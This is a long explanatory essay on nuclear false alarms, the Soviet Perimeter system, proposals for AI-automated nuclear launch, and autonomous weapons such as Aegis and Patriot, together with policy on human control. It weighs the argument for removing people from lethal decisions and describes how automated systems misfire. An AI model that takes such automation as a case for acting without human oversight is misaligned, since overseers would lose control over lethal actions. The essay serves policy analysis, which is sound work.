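On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force, for most of an hour. The Air Force traced the problem to a badly seated circuit card in one launch control centre. Five centres shared responsibility for the squadron so that any of them could take over for the others, but they all used the same communications network, and the faulty equipment disrupted it for all five.

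Officials said the President could still have launched the missiles by radio from specially equipped aircraft. Such an aircraft has to be airborne and within range, so this backup might have taken time. The other 400 Minuteman missiles, the submarines and the bombers were unaffected, so it is hard to imagine an enemy escaping retaliation because of this fault alone.

Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, was more worried. He wrote that the crews could not have fired the missiles on a presidential order or noticed somebody else trying to launch them. The outage therefore weakened both positive and negative control. Nobody ordered a launch that morning, so the outage caused no missed action, but it shows how one could happen without any attack on the command system.

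### What caught the errors?

Independent sensors were the main safeguard in the American false alarms. A clear example came on 3 October 1979, when the Pentagon called Odom at four in the morning because a West Coast radar had reported, with "high confidence", a submarine-launched missile due to land off Oregon. No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted moment of impact was passing. The duty officer considered a higher-level conference that would have included the national security adviser, but decided against it. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

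Odom wrote to his superior that same day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that he had found it "chilling" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He noted that he could have put the President on the line instantly, but the President would have had only uncertain data and no basis for a confident decision. The second radar and a short wait improved the evidence, which a faster connection would not have done.

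Independent sensors are a weaker check when they do not report at the same time. Soviet radars could not check the satellites in the first minutes of Petrov's alarm. In June 1980, the sensors were independent of the faulty chip, but the bomber crews ran to their planes before anyone finished comparing the data.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early scepticism about the 1979 warning to low tension between the superpowers. In signal detection terms, officers thought real attacks were rare, so they needed more evidence to believe in one. This protection against false alarms weakens in a crisis, when people expect an attack and a false warning could do the most harm. It also gives an attacker a reason to strike during a calm period.

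If one person's judgement was ever decisive, it was in Petrov's case. An American story suggests how little time such a person may have. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report an attack, and that Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang back to say the report was false. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, but it may have come in June 1980, because reports from the period put the November alarm in mid-morning, Washington time. Gates's story is second-hand, and Brown's official account of 1979 does not mention it.

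### Do near misses show that the system worked?

Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the most influential case for fragility, tests two theories of accidents against the history of American nuclear weapons. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that serious accidents are "normal", meaning inevitable in the long run, in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Other researchers, who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, thought organisations could be highly reliable if they put safety first, built in redundancy, trained constantly and learned from their mistakes.

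Sagan found more support for Perrow than for the optimists in the nuclear record, although he had expected the reverse because there had been no accidental war. In one of his examples, from 28 October 1962, the last day of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They told NORAD that a missile was about to hit Florida. Neither the test nor the satellite was dangerous alone, and designers would probably not have planned for both at once.

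He applies the same reasoning to the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The sensors might have seemed to confirm the false data if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of those alarms, and officers might have reacted more strongly if relations had been worse. He also thinks officials protected their belief in the system by blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than a design that let a single fault send out convincing warnings. His view gets some support from GAO, which found in 1985 that false events had continued even though NORAD had worked on their causes.

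Brown drew the opposite conclusion from the same events, telling Carter in 1979 that the system had corrected its errors before they could spread dangerously. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war. They argued that people had correctly judged the false data, and that senior leaders would still have had to make many decisions after bombers started their engines before an attack could happen. The defence analyst Peter Huessy uses their findings in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* to rebut the claim that false warnings nearly led to war. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that there are no known cases of accidental war, and that accidents have raised tensions without leading to escalation. GAO's auditors took a middle position. They told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature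 reactions", a much weaker claim than that they had nearly started a war.

The number of harmless alarms cannot settle how likely an alarm is to end in a nuclear launch. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 missile display conferences about possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980, or about 98 a year. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and none went further. If alarms continued at that rate for 40 years and each had a one in 10,000 chance of ending in a launch, the chance of at least one launch would be about one in three. If each had a one in a million chance, it would be about 0.4%. Forty years without a launch would be unsurprising in both cases. The calculation also gives every alarm the same risk, although a few that arrive during a crisis may carry most of it.

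Near misses provide better evidence about the safeguards that failed than about those that held. Goldsboro is strong evidence that three of the bomb's safety mechanisms could fail together. The fourth held, but one success is weak evidence that it was reliable, and the accidental operation of similar switches suggests it was not. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 show that officers could recognise crude errors in peacetime, but not whether a president would have resisted a convincing false warning in a crisis. On that question, Sagan's caution is better founded than Brown's reassurance. But Sagan's theory does not show how likely the worst outcome was, and some popular accounts overstate that likelihood by assuming that every remaining check would have failed.

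### The cases nobody counts

All of these arguments depend on which cases have become public. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of when its computers or communications equipment sent out false data. Its spokesmen guessed that this happened two or three times a year. A smaller alarm on 28 May 1980, when one display showed 9,000 missiles for a few seconds, did not become public until 2012. The National Security Archive was still publishing new material on Odom's Oregon call in *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

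Most of the documented cases are American, largely because the United States has released more records than other nuclear-armed states. A simple count of incidents would therefore make the most open country look the most dangerous. Secrecy hides cases, which makes the world look safer than it was, while retelling tends to make the known cases more dramatic, and there is no reason to think that these opposite biases cancel out. Observation is also limited because a false alarm that ended in a full nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

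Missed actions are even harder to count. A false alarm sets off telephone calls, engine starts and investigations, but a launch system that would have failed leaves no such trace if nobody orders a launch. Crews discovered the fault at F.E. Warren because they continuously monitor their missiles. A fault that appeared only when somebody sent a real order could go unnoticed for years. The short list of known missed actions is therefore poor evidence that strict controls do little harm to reliability.

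Tests fill part of this gap. In March 1980, American sensors detected four missiles that a Soviet submarine force launched in training, which is some evidence that the sensors would have detected a real attack. Air forces and navies also fire unarmed missiles to check that they fly. But Narang noted that fully testing a system meant to work after a nuclear attack would require an actual nuclear attack.

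## Should a machine be able to launch nuclear weapons when no one can give the order?

The Soviet Union built a system for retaliating if a nuclear attack killed the people who could give the order. Its official name was Perimeter, though Western writers often call it "Dead Hand". It entered service in January 1985. Soviet planners feared that accurate American missiles, fired from submarines near the coast, could destroy the leadership within minutes, before anyone in Moscow had decided what to do. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that the system was still operational.

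### How Perimeter passed on the decision

Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from interviews with former Soviet officers and engineers, especially Valery Yarynich, who helped develop it. In his account, the system was nearly dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs that a nuclear weapon had exploded on Soviet soil.

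If the sensors detected an explosion, Perimeter checked its communication links to the General Staff, the top military command. If the links worked, people who could order a counterattack were probably alive, so the system would shut down after 15 minutes to an hour without further signs of attack. If the links were dead, it transferred launch authority to the officers on duty in a protected bunker. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) gives much the same sequence.

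The journalist David Hoffman describes three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker deep underground. If they chose to retaliate, they would launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the remaining missiles.

This is a form of pre-delegation, but it automates decisions that Eisenhower's instructions left to people. An American commander had to judge whether an attack had occurred and whether he had lost contact with Washington. Perimeter used instruments to determine both and left people only the decision to launch. It also required stronger evidence than a missile warning, because its instruments had to detect an explosion. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 would not have met that requirement.

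The system's two main conditions were not independent, however. A single explosion in Moscow could set off the sensors and cut the lines to the General Staff. An accident with a Soviet warhead might do both, and the officers in the bunker would have had little way to tell it from an American strike. Leaving the system off in peacetime limited this danger to crises, but an accident would look most like an attack during a crisis.

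### Was it ever fully automatic?

Former officials contradict one another about automatic launch. In 1992, Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said that Russia had a system that would launch all its missiles automatically, even if every command centre was gone. The same year, Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the General Staff on doctrine, said that the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, from a Soviet missile research institute, said in 1993 that engineers had designed an automatic version but that Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev had turned it down on Korobushin's advice.

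Later accounts mostly indicate that a launch required a human decision. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, described the system as automated in 1993 but was calling it "semi-automatic" by 2007. The nuclear researcher Pavel Podvig also says that a launch needed human input.

Some of the disagreement may arise because people are describing different steps. Blair said in 1993 that many Russian missiles could fire automatically after receiving a signal from the command rockets. A system could therefore be automatic from the bunker to the missile silo and still depend on three people in the bunker. That would reconcile several of the accounts, though not Danilevich's statement that better warning systems had made the idea unnecessary. Nearly all of this evidence is testimony from memory, and it can't establish how Russia has set up the system today.

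### A reason to wait

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. A Soviet leader who received an unconfirmed warning might otherwise think he had to launch at once or lose the chance to retaliate. He could instead switch the system on and wait, knowing that his death would not prevent retaliation. Aleksandr Zheleznyakov, who has also described the system publicly, said its purpose was to cool down "hotheads and extremists".

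Suppose that launching on a false warning is nine times as bad as losing the ability to retaliate against a real attack. Under the threshold formula, a leader should then launch only if the warning is more than 90% likely to be real. If Perimeter would still deliver the retaliation in nine cases out of ten, the expected loss from waiting during a real attack is only a tenth as large, and the threshold rises to about 98.9%. A warning that is 95% likely to be real would therefore justify launching if the country had no Perimeter system, but not if it had one.

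Perimeter's secrecy fits this explanation better than it fits deterrence, because a system can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about it. Eisenhower's secret instructions had the same problem. Former officials discussed Perimeter openly only in the early 1990s, after the Cold War.

The reasoning depends on the leader trusting the system during a few minutes of extreme stress. It also applies to anything that makes the ability to retaliate likely to survive, such as submarines at sea whose crews have orders for what to do if the government is destroyed. It therefore supports assured retaliation, but gives no particular reason to remove the three officers from the bunker.

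### The proposal for an American version

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made the best-known case for an American equivalent in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, a 2019 article in War on the Rocks. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's summary, they argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave much less time to respond to a first strike, and that if an enemy can destroy the command system before the President decides, its leaders may think they can attack and escape retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin concluded that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", though they admitted this might seem unfathomable.

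The argument for automation is strongest when automation is compared with the realistic alternatives. A president with five minutes can launch on a warning that may be false, or wait and perhaps die before giving an order. The government can give generals authority to launch in advance, but they may be frightened or badly informed. Software would apply conditions that calmer people had written beforehand. AI might also be better than people at combining large amounts of sensor data under time pressure, which would reduce both false alarms and missed attacks.

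Very few scholars support automating the launch itself. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, whose 2021 article described how AI could strengthen nuclear stability, wanted a human in the loop for any use of the weapons.

Perimeter was comparatively cautious because it waited for explosions and then for silence from the General Staff. Shorter warning times make that caution harder to keep. A system meant to launch before the enemy's missiles land would have to act on radar and satellite data, which have been wrong before. If it waited for explosions instead, speed would matter much less, and there might be time for a surviving person to decide.

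### What could go wrong without a person?

Nobody can train or test launch software on a real nuclear exchange, because none has happened. Designers would have to use simulations, which contain only the situations that somebody thought of. Petrov doubted his satellites partly because their reports didn't match how he expected a real attack to look, and designers would have had to build that expectation into a program in advance.

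Speed can also remove the chance to correct an error. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes. Unlike the market, a city would not recover from a nuclear strike.

An opponent might also tamper with the system. In war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics, many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in the other side's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. A state that relied on automated retaliation would have to worry that an enemy could disable the system or that someone else could trigger it.

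In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, accepts that AI could improve warning and help to verify arms control. But he thinks the risks of much faster decisions or less human involvement in launches probably outweigh these benefits. He is especially worried about AI that could track submarines and mobile missile launchers, the forces most likely to survive a first strike. A state that feared losing them would have more reason to strike early, and automated launch on either side would add to the danger. He adds that the mere belief that a rival is reducing human oversight could be destabilising.

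That last point also weakens the case for an American Dead Hand as a deterrent. The United States would have to tell its rivals about the system for it to deter them, and they might respond by automating too.

### Are automated threats more convincing?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a threat works better when a machine will carry it out. They registered their hypotheses before running three survey experiments in Britain, two on the public and one on Members of Parliament.

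All participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not explicitly threaten nuclear use. In the explicit version, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO did so. In the automated version, he added that AI would launch the weapon if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Participants also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

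In the first study, making the threat explicit rather than vague raised the share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon from 35% to 56%. It also lowered support for crossing Putin's red line from 54% to 45%.

The table shows what automation added to a threat that was already explicit.

| Measure | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
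|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | 0.56 points higher, not significant |
| Opposition to crossing the red line | Higher, with 20% strongly opposed instead of 10.9% | Higher, but not significant | 0.18 higher on a seven-point scale |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

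The public found automated threats more credible in both studies, but the MPs did not. The MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% with or without automation, but were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when a machine would respond. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. These explanations came after the results, and the study did not test them.

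Chance could also explain the result for MPs, since there were only 117 of them and the effect was 0.18 on a seven-point scale, although the researchers had predicted its direction. The results for the public are firmer but less relevant, because the public doesn't decide how NATO responds.

The experiments also concern nuclear blackmail, in which an aggressor threatens to use nuclear weapons first. They don't test whether a system like Perimeter deters a nuclear attack. Threats to retaliate for a nuclear attack on one's own country are already fairly believable, so automation would make less difference to them. Worryingly, it could help most with threats that a sane leader would be reluctant to carry out.

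### Why credibility costs control

The theory behind the experiments comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who compared nuclear confrontations to the game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car, because the other driver then knows that only he can prevent the crash.

A threat to start a nuclear war has the same weakness as a threat not to swerve in a game of chicken. Carrying it out would be disastrous for the person who made it, and the opponent knows this. An automated system removes the choice. A leader who keeps a secret override can still change his mind, but if the opponent finds out about it, the threat loses much of the credibility it gained from automation. The leader therefore gains credibility only to the extent that he can't stop a launch, including a mistaken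 one.

Suppose automation makes an opponent back down in 59 crises out of 100 instead of 50. The leader wins nine more disputes. In the other 41, the opponent crosses the line and the machine launches its weapons as designed, although a human leader could have decided that Estonia was not worth a nuclear war. False alarms would add to those 41 launches.

False alarms would cause more mistaken launches. Under the order in the experiment, a radar track that looked like a NATO missile would be enough for a launch. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 could have met that condition in its first few minutes. Such a launch would count as a mistaken action, since Putin had authorised it.

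Real opponents would also want proof that the system was on. The participants got that proof from their intelligence agencies, but a government has good reason to hide how its nuclear command system works. Showing enough to convince an enemy might also show the enemy how to disable the system. A government could avoid the danger of automation by bluffing, but it would lose much of the benefit if opponents suspected a bluff.

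### What governments have promised

Shanahan reports that France, Britain and the United States made an early commitment, in a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could cover warning and advice, although the working paper does not mention AI. A draft American declaration on military AI had similar wording, but the final version published by the State Department does not mention nuclear weapons.

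In October 2024, a Biden administration national security memo prohibited using AI to get round existing launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. China had resisted a public declaration until 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Renshaw and Hunnicutt quote this White House wording in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that this was a shared declaration, not a formal agreement.

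Section 1638 of the American defence act for fiscal year 2025 sets out a principle of positive human action, but it covers only what happens after the President has decided and applies only to the United States.

In May 2026, before President Trump met Xi in Beijing, two think tanks argued for building on the Lima statement. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) said the statement had eased fears that major powers might automate launch decisions. CNAS (2026) thought Trump could go much further, starting with nuclear weapons.

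During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The Chinese list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has no item on AI and nuclear launch. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

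Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The second statement is narrower, since many military decisions are not major actions. Either would cover a nuclear launch, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks AsiaOne reported.

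The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention an agreement on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

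Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen that day. He, Trump and Xi declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Xinhua's text of the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI. The omission matters because Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, Britain and the United States as having committed to limit AI and automation in nuclear command, but not Russia, which built Perimeter. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not on the list either.

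### What would count as human control?

Perimeter, as most later accounts describe it, would arguably comply with the Lima statement, because three people in a bunker would make the decision. A fully automatic version might comply too, because a leader who switched it on could say that he had already made the decision and the machine was only carrying it out. Section 1638 is stricter on this point because it concerns human action in carrying out a decision, though people could still argue about how much one action can trigger.

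The commitments would also be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a missile whether a person or a program would order its launch. Even so, a public promise may make it more embarrassing for an official to propose automatic launch, and it gives other governments something to ask about.

### AI in warning and advice

Governments seem more likely to use AI to inform a nuclear decision than to make one. General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", with humans keeping authority and accountability. Shanahan quotes this but also writes that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications systems or formal decision procedures. The two statements are hard to reconcile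 unless many uses of AI in nuclear decisions don't count as putting it in "directly".

By June 2026, AI work inside NC3 included at least cybersecurity. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear uses of AI were still a lower priority at the Pentagon. The department was focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used it for intelligence and planning in recent operations in Iran. They call China's 2024 commitment a valuable first step and think much work remains.

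Shanahan worries most about ordinary systems of that kind. The Air Force alone has more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many others feed information into them. An AI model might misidentify a vehicle in a satellite image, an analyst might use the result in a report, and the report might shape the options a president sees. Nobody would have put AI in charge of anything nuclear, and the president might not know that AI had contributed.

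He also considered the language models of September 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have become much more capable since then, so brittleness is now a weaker objection. But they still have no record of real nuclear attacks to learn from, and people may check them less carefully as they improve.

According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and fed it selected data that tended to confirm existing suspicions. Although VRYAN could not launch weapons itself, its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983, when the Soviets raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

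AI could still make warning systems safer. It could reduce false alarms by distinguishing rockets from reflections more accurately, and give leaders more time to think by detecting an attack sooner. The danger is partly in how it presents its results. American officers recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing the warning display with satellites and radars that showed nothing. A system that merges these sources into one estimate could hide the kind of disagreement that revealed those errors.

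Shanahan wants detailed studies now of how AI affects the whole chain, because there may be no time for them in a crisis. He also wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A president would then know that a machine had contributed to the advice, but not whether the advice was right. The Lima wording requires only that a person make the decision, and a president who launches because software rates an attack as 97% likely has still done that.

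## How much should automatic defences be allowed to do without asking?

Non-nuclear weapons that can fire without a person approving each shot have been in service for decades. Many warships carry Phalanx, a gun that can use its own radar to find an incoming missile, classify it as a threat and shoot at it. A missile that skims the waves may come over the horizon only a minute or so before it hits, so if the crew had to approve each shot, the gun would often fire too late.

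A wrong shot from an automatic defensive weapon does far less harm than a wrong nuclear launch, so by the threshold formula these gates should open more readily. But a wrong shot can still kill hundreds of people. Official inquiries into incidents in the Gulf region describe both cases where a weapon was fired when it shouldn't have been and cases where it wasn't fired when it should have been.

### A ship that held its fire

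On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. Stark never fired back. Its Phalanx gun was on standby, a mode in which it does not engage targets by itself, and the crew did not ready the decoy launchers in time. The ship's structure blocked a radar that could have guided its missiles, and nobody turned the ship to give the radar a clear view.

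The crew knew about the aircraft. An American radar plane had reported it about an hour earlier, and Stark radioed it shortly before the missiles hit. But the ship's sensors did not detect the missiles, and a lookout saw the first one only seconds before impact. Iraqi pilots regularly flew over the Gulf to strike Iranian shipping and had not attacked American warships, so an attack seemed unlikely.

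The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found that the rules of engagement already allowed the captain to defend his ship without waiting to be hit. This was a missed action in the strict sense, because he had the authority and did not use it. The Navy removed him from command and made its rules for the Gulf more explicit about firing first at an aircraft that showed hostile intent.

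Automatic mode might not have saved the ship, because the gun was at the stern and the missiles came from towards the bow, where the ship's structure may have blocked its fire. Automatic mode also had a serious drawback in waters full of friendly and neutral traffic. Phalanx selects targets largely by how they move and can't check whether an aircraft is friendly.

### A crew that fired at an airliner

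Less than 14 months later, on 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. Vincennes had Aegis, a combined radar, computer and missile system with settings that range from manual control to automatic firing. The crew had it in a semi-automatic mode, in which people decided what to shoot at, and Captain Will Rogers decided to fire.

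The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Crew members identified the approaching aircraft as an F-14 fighter and told Rogers it was descending towards them. The data recorded by Aegis showed it climbing and sending a civilian identification code. The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that an operator had probably picked up a military signal from a different aircraft, on the ground at the Iranian airfield, and attributed it to the airliner. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The airliner did not answer his ship's radio warnings. The commander of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft and judged it was not a threat.

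Fogarty's team found that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how people read its data. They recommended better displays because the large screens did not show an aircraft's altitude. The Navy started a research programme on decisions under stress. The United States paid compensation to the victims' families in 1996 without admitting liability. Iran has never accepted that the shooting was an honest mistake.

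The officers on Vincennes knew what had happened to Stark. In signal detection terms, the Navy had responded to a miss by lowering the threshold for firing, which didn't help crews tell a fighter from an airliner. The rules made it easier for a crew that had misread the evidence to act on it, but they didn't cause the disaster alone, as the commander of Sides had the same rules and didn't fire.

### Patriot in 2003

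Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing the two-man crew of a British Tornado in March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 in April.

In the first case, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The crew checked for an electronic identification signal and got no reply, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide and launched, as their rules allowed. The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The battery was also working without its full communications equipment, so the crew lacked wider information about allied flights that might have corrected the error.

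Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby as a precaution. On 2 April, a false ballistic missile track appeared and an order went out to make the launchers ready. By most accounts, the system was in automatic mode, so readying a launcher was enough to make it fire. The person who took this last human step did not mean to launch anything.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust it. That approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, though many sorties never came near a battery. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a small error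 rate was enough to kill allied crews. The board recommended better identification of friendly aircraft and more control by operators.

### Is more human control the remedy?

Too little human control was probably the problem with Patriot. In the Vincennes case, the machine had the right data and people misread them, so a program that applied sensible conditions to those data might not have fired. On Stark, people had control and didn't use it in time. Keeping a human in control would therefore directly address only one of the three failures.

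Choosing a mode is a form of pre-delegation. A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic decides in advance to let it fire on every object that meets its criteria until someone switches it off. That may be right while missiles are likely but wrong an hour later, when a friendly helicopter is returning. Patriot's crews had settings for a war with many missiles and few friendly aircraft, but they faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

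These were all older systems that followed rules programmers had written. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that weapons based on machine learning fail differently. Their performance can drop sharply in conditions unlike those in training or testing, sometimes because of changes that a person would consider irrelevant. For example, a targeting model tested only in temperate Europe might do badly in the tropics, and its operators might not notice. A patrol system on a tense border might mistake warning shots for an attack and fire back. The paper calls for extra oversight of weapons that can't work without machine learning and use it to help decide, or advise on, the use of lethal force.

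Most of their examples are scenarios, not measured failures, and Patriot shows that older software could also fail in a setting its designers hadn't prepared for. But investigators could find Patriot's overly broad criterion and engineers could rewrite it, whereas a trained neural network may have no single rule to correct.

### What the Pentagon's directive allows

American policy on such weapons is in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the latest version as of March 2026 was from January 2023. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Details of the 2023 text may therefore have changed.

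That text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before anyone fields it. Defences that have to act faster than people can are exempt from this review if they meet several conditions:

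- An operator supervises the weapon.
- Its targets are "materiel", meaning equipment and not people.
- It defends a base with people on it, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard.
- It is there to stop attacks that leave very little time or that come in overwhelming numbers.

A similar exemption covers the defence of drones and crewless vessels on operations. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary approval and testing. They must also keep each engagement within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or get further input from the operator, which gives the gate a "hold" option. Operators need clear information on what the system is doing and a clear way to turn it off.

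The argument for giving the lightest review to weapons that act with the least human input is that failing to stop a missile could kill everyone aboard a ship, while a correct shot destroys only the missile. The weakness is that the exemption depends on what the weapon's users intend to shoot at. The Patriot crew in 2003 intended to hit a missile, but the object on their screen was a Tornado jet with two men in it. A supervising operator who has only a minute and sees only the system's own classification will seldom be able to catch that error.

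People have long disagreed about what the directive means. A former official whose office rewrote it says in War on the Rocks that many in the Pentagon believed the 2012 version banned autonomous weapons, while campaigners seemed to think the department was stockpiling them. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new version failed to clarify ambiguous parts of the old one, including the phrase about appropriate human judgement.

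There is still confusion about what the directive requires. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published before the deadline for the update, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text requires only an appropriate level of human judgement, which can mean a decision to switch the weapon on, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A Senate defence bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, but NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't define that either. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update, was fairly relaxed about another revision because he expects the military to want reliable weapons, but he would still like Congress to write the human role in decisions on force into law.

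The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities at all, although automatic responses are especially tempting there.

### Nuclear and cyber pre-delegation

Feaver and Geers compare Eisenhower's advance instructions for nuclear use with the authority a government might give its cyber commanders. They find three similarities, each of which is a reason to grant authority in advance.

One is speed, which is why they think some automation is inevitable. Even a commander with permission to act alone may be too slow, so allowing a machine to respond is the closer equivalent of nuclear pre-delegation.

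Attacks also come as a surprise, often through flaws that only the attacker knows about. When Feaver and Geers wrote, antivirus companies were already collecting more than 100,000 new samples of malicious code a day, and many attacks still got through. This makes it hard to write precise conditions in advance. Eisenhower's drafters had trouble defining even an attack by bombers and submarines. Feaver and Geers conclude that cyber authority may have to be more flexible than nuclear authority, but vague conditions leave more room for mistaken action.

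The last similarity is specialisation. Few political leaders understand computer networks well enough to direct a response during an attack. Rules made beforehand would let them decide calmly what outcomes they want and leave the technical choices to specialists. But authority would have to be delegated further down the chain of command than nuclear authority was, and Eisenhower worried about delegating nuclear authority beyond six or seven senior commanders.

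Cyber attacks differ from missile attacks in two ways that support the opposite conclusion. One is attribution, or establishing who is responsible. A ballistic missile has "a return address", while most cyber investigations end at a hacked, abandoned computer. In 2008, the American military found malicious code on its classified networks and suspected a foreign intelligence service, perhaps a Russian one, but could not prove it.

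Impact also matters. Cyberattacks are far more common than nuclear attacks but much less destructive, so there is less reason to accept the risks of authorising a response in advance. Responses can also spread, since civilian and military traffic uses the same wires, and an attacker may be working through a server that a hospital or power company needs. A counterattack that disrupted public health services could lead to war crimes charges.

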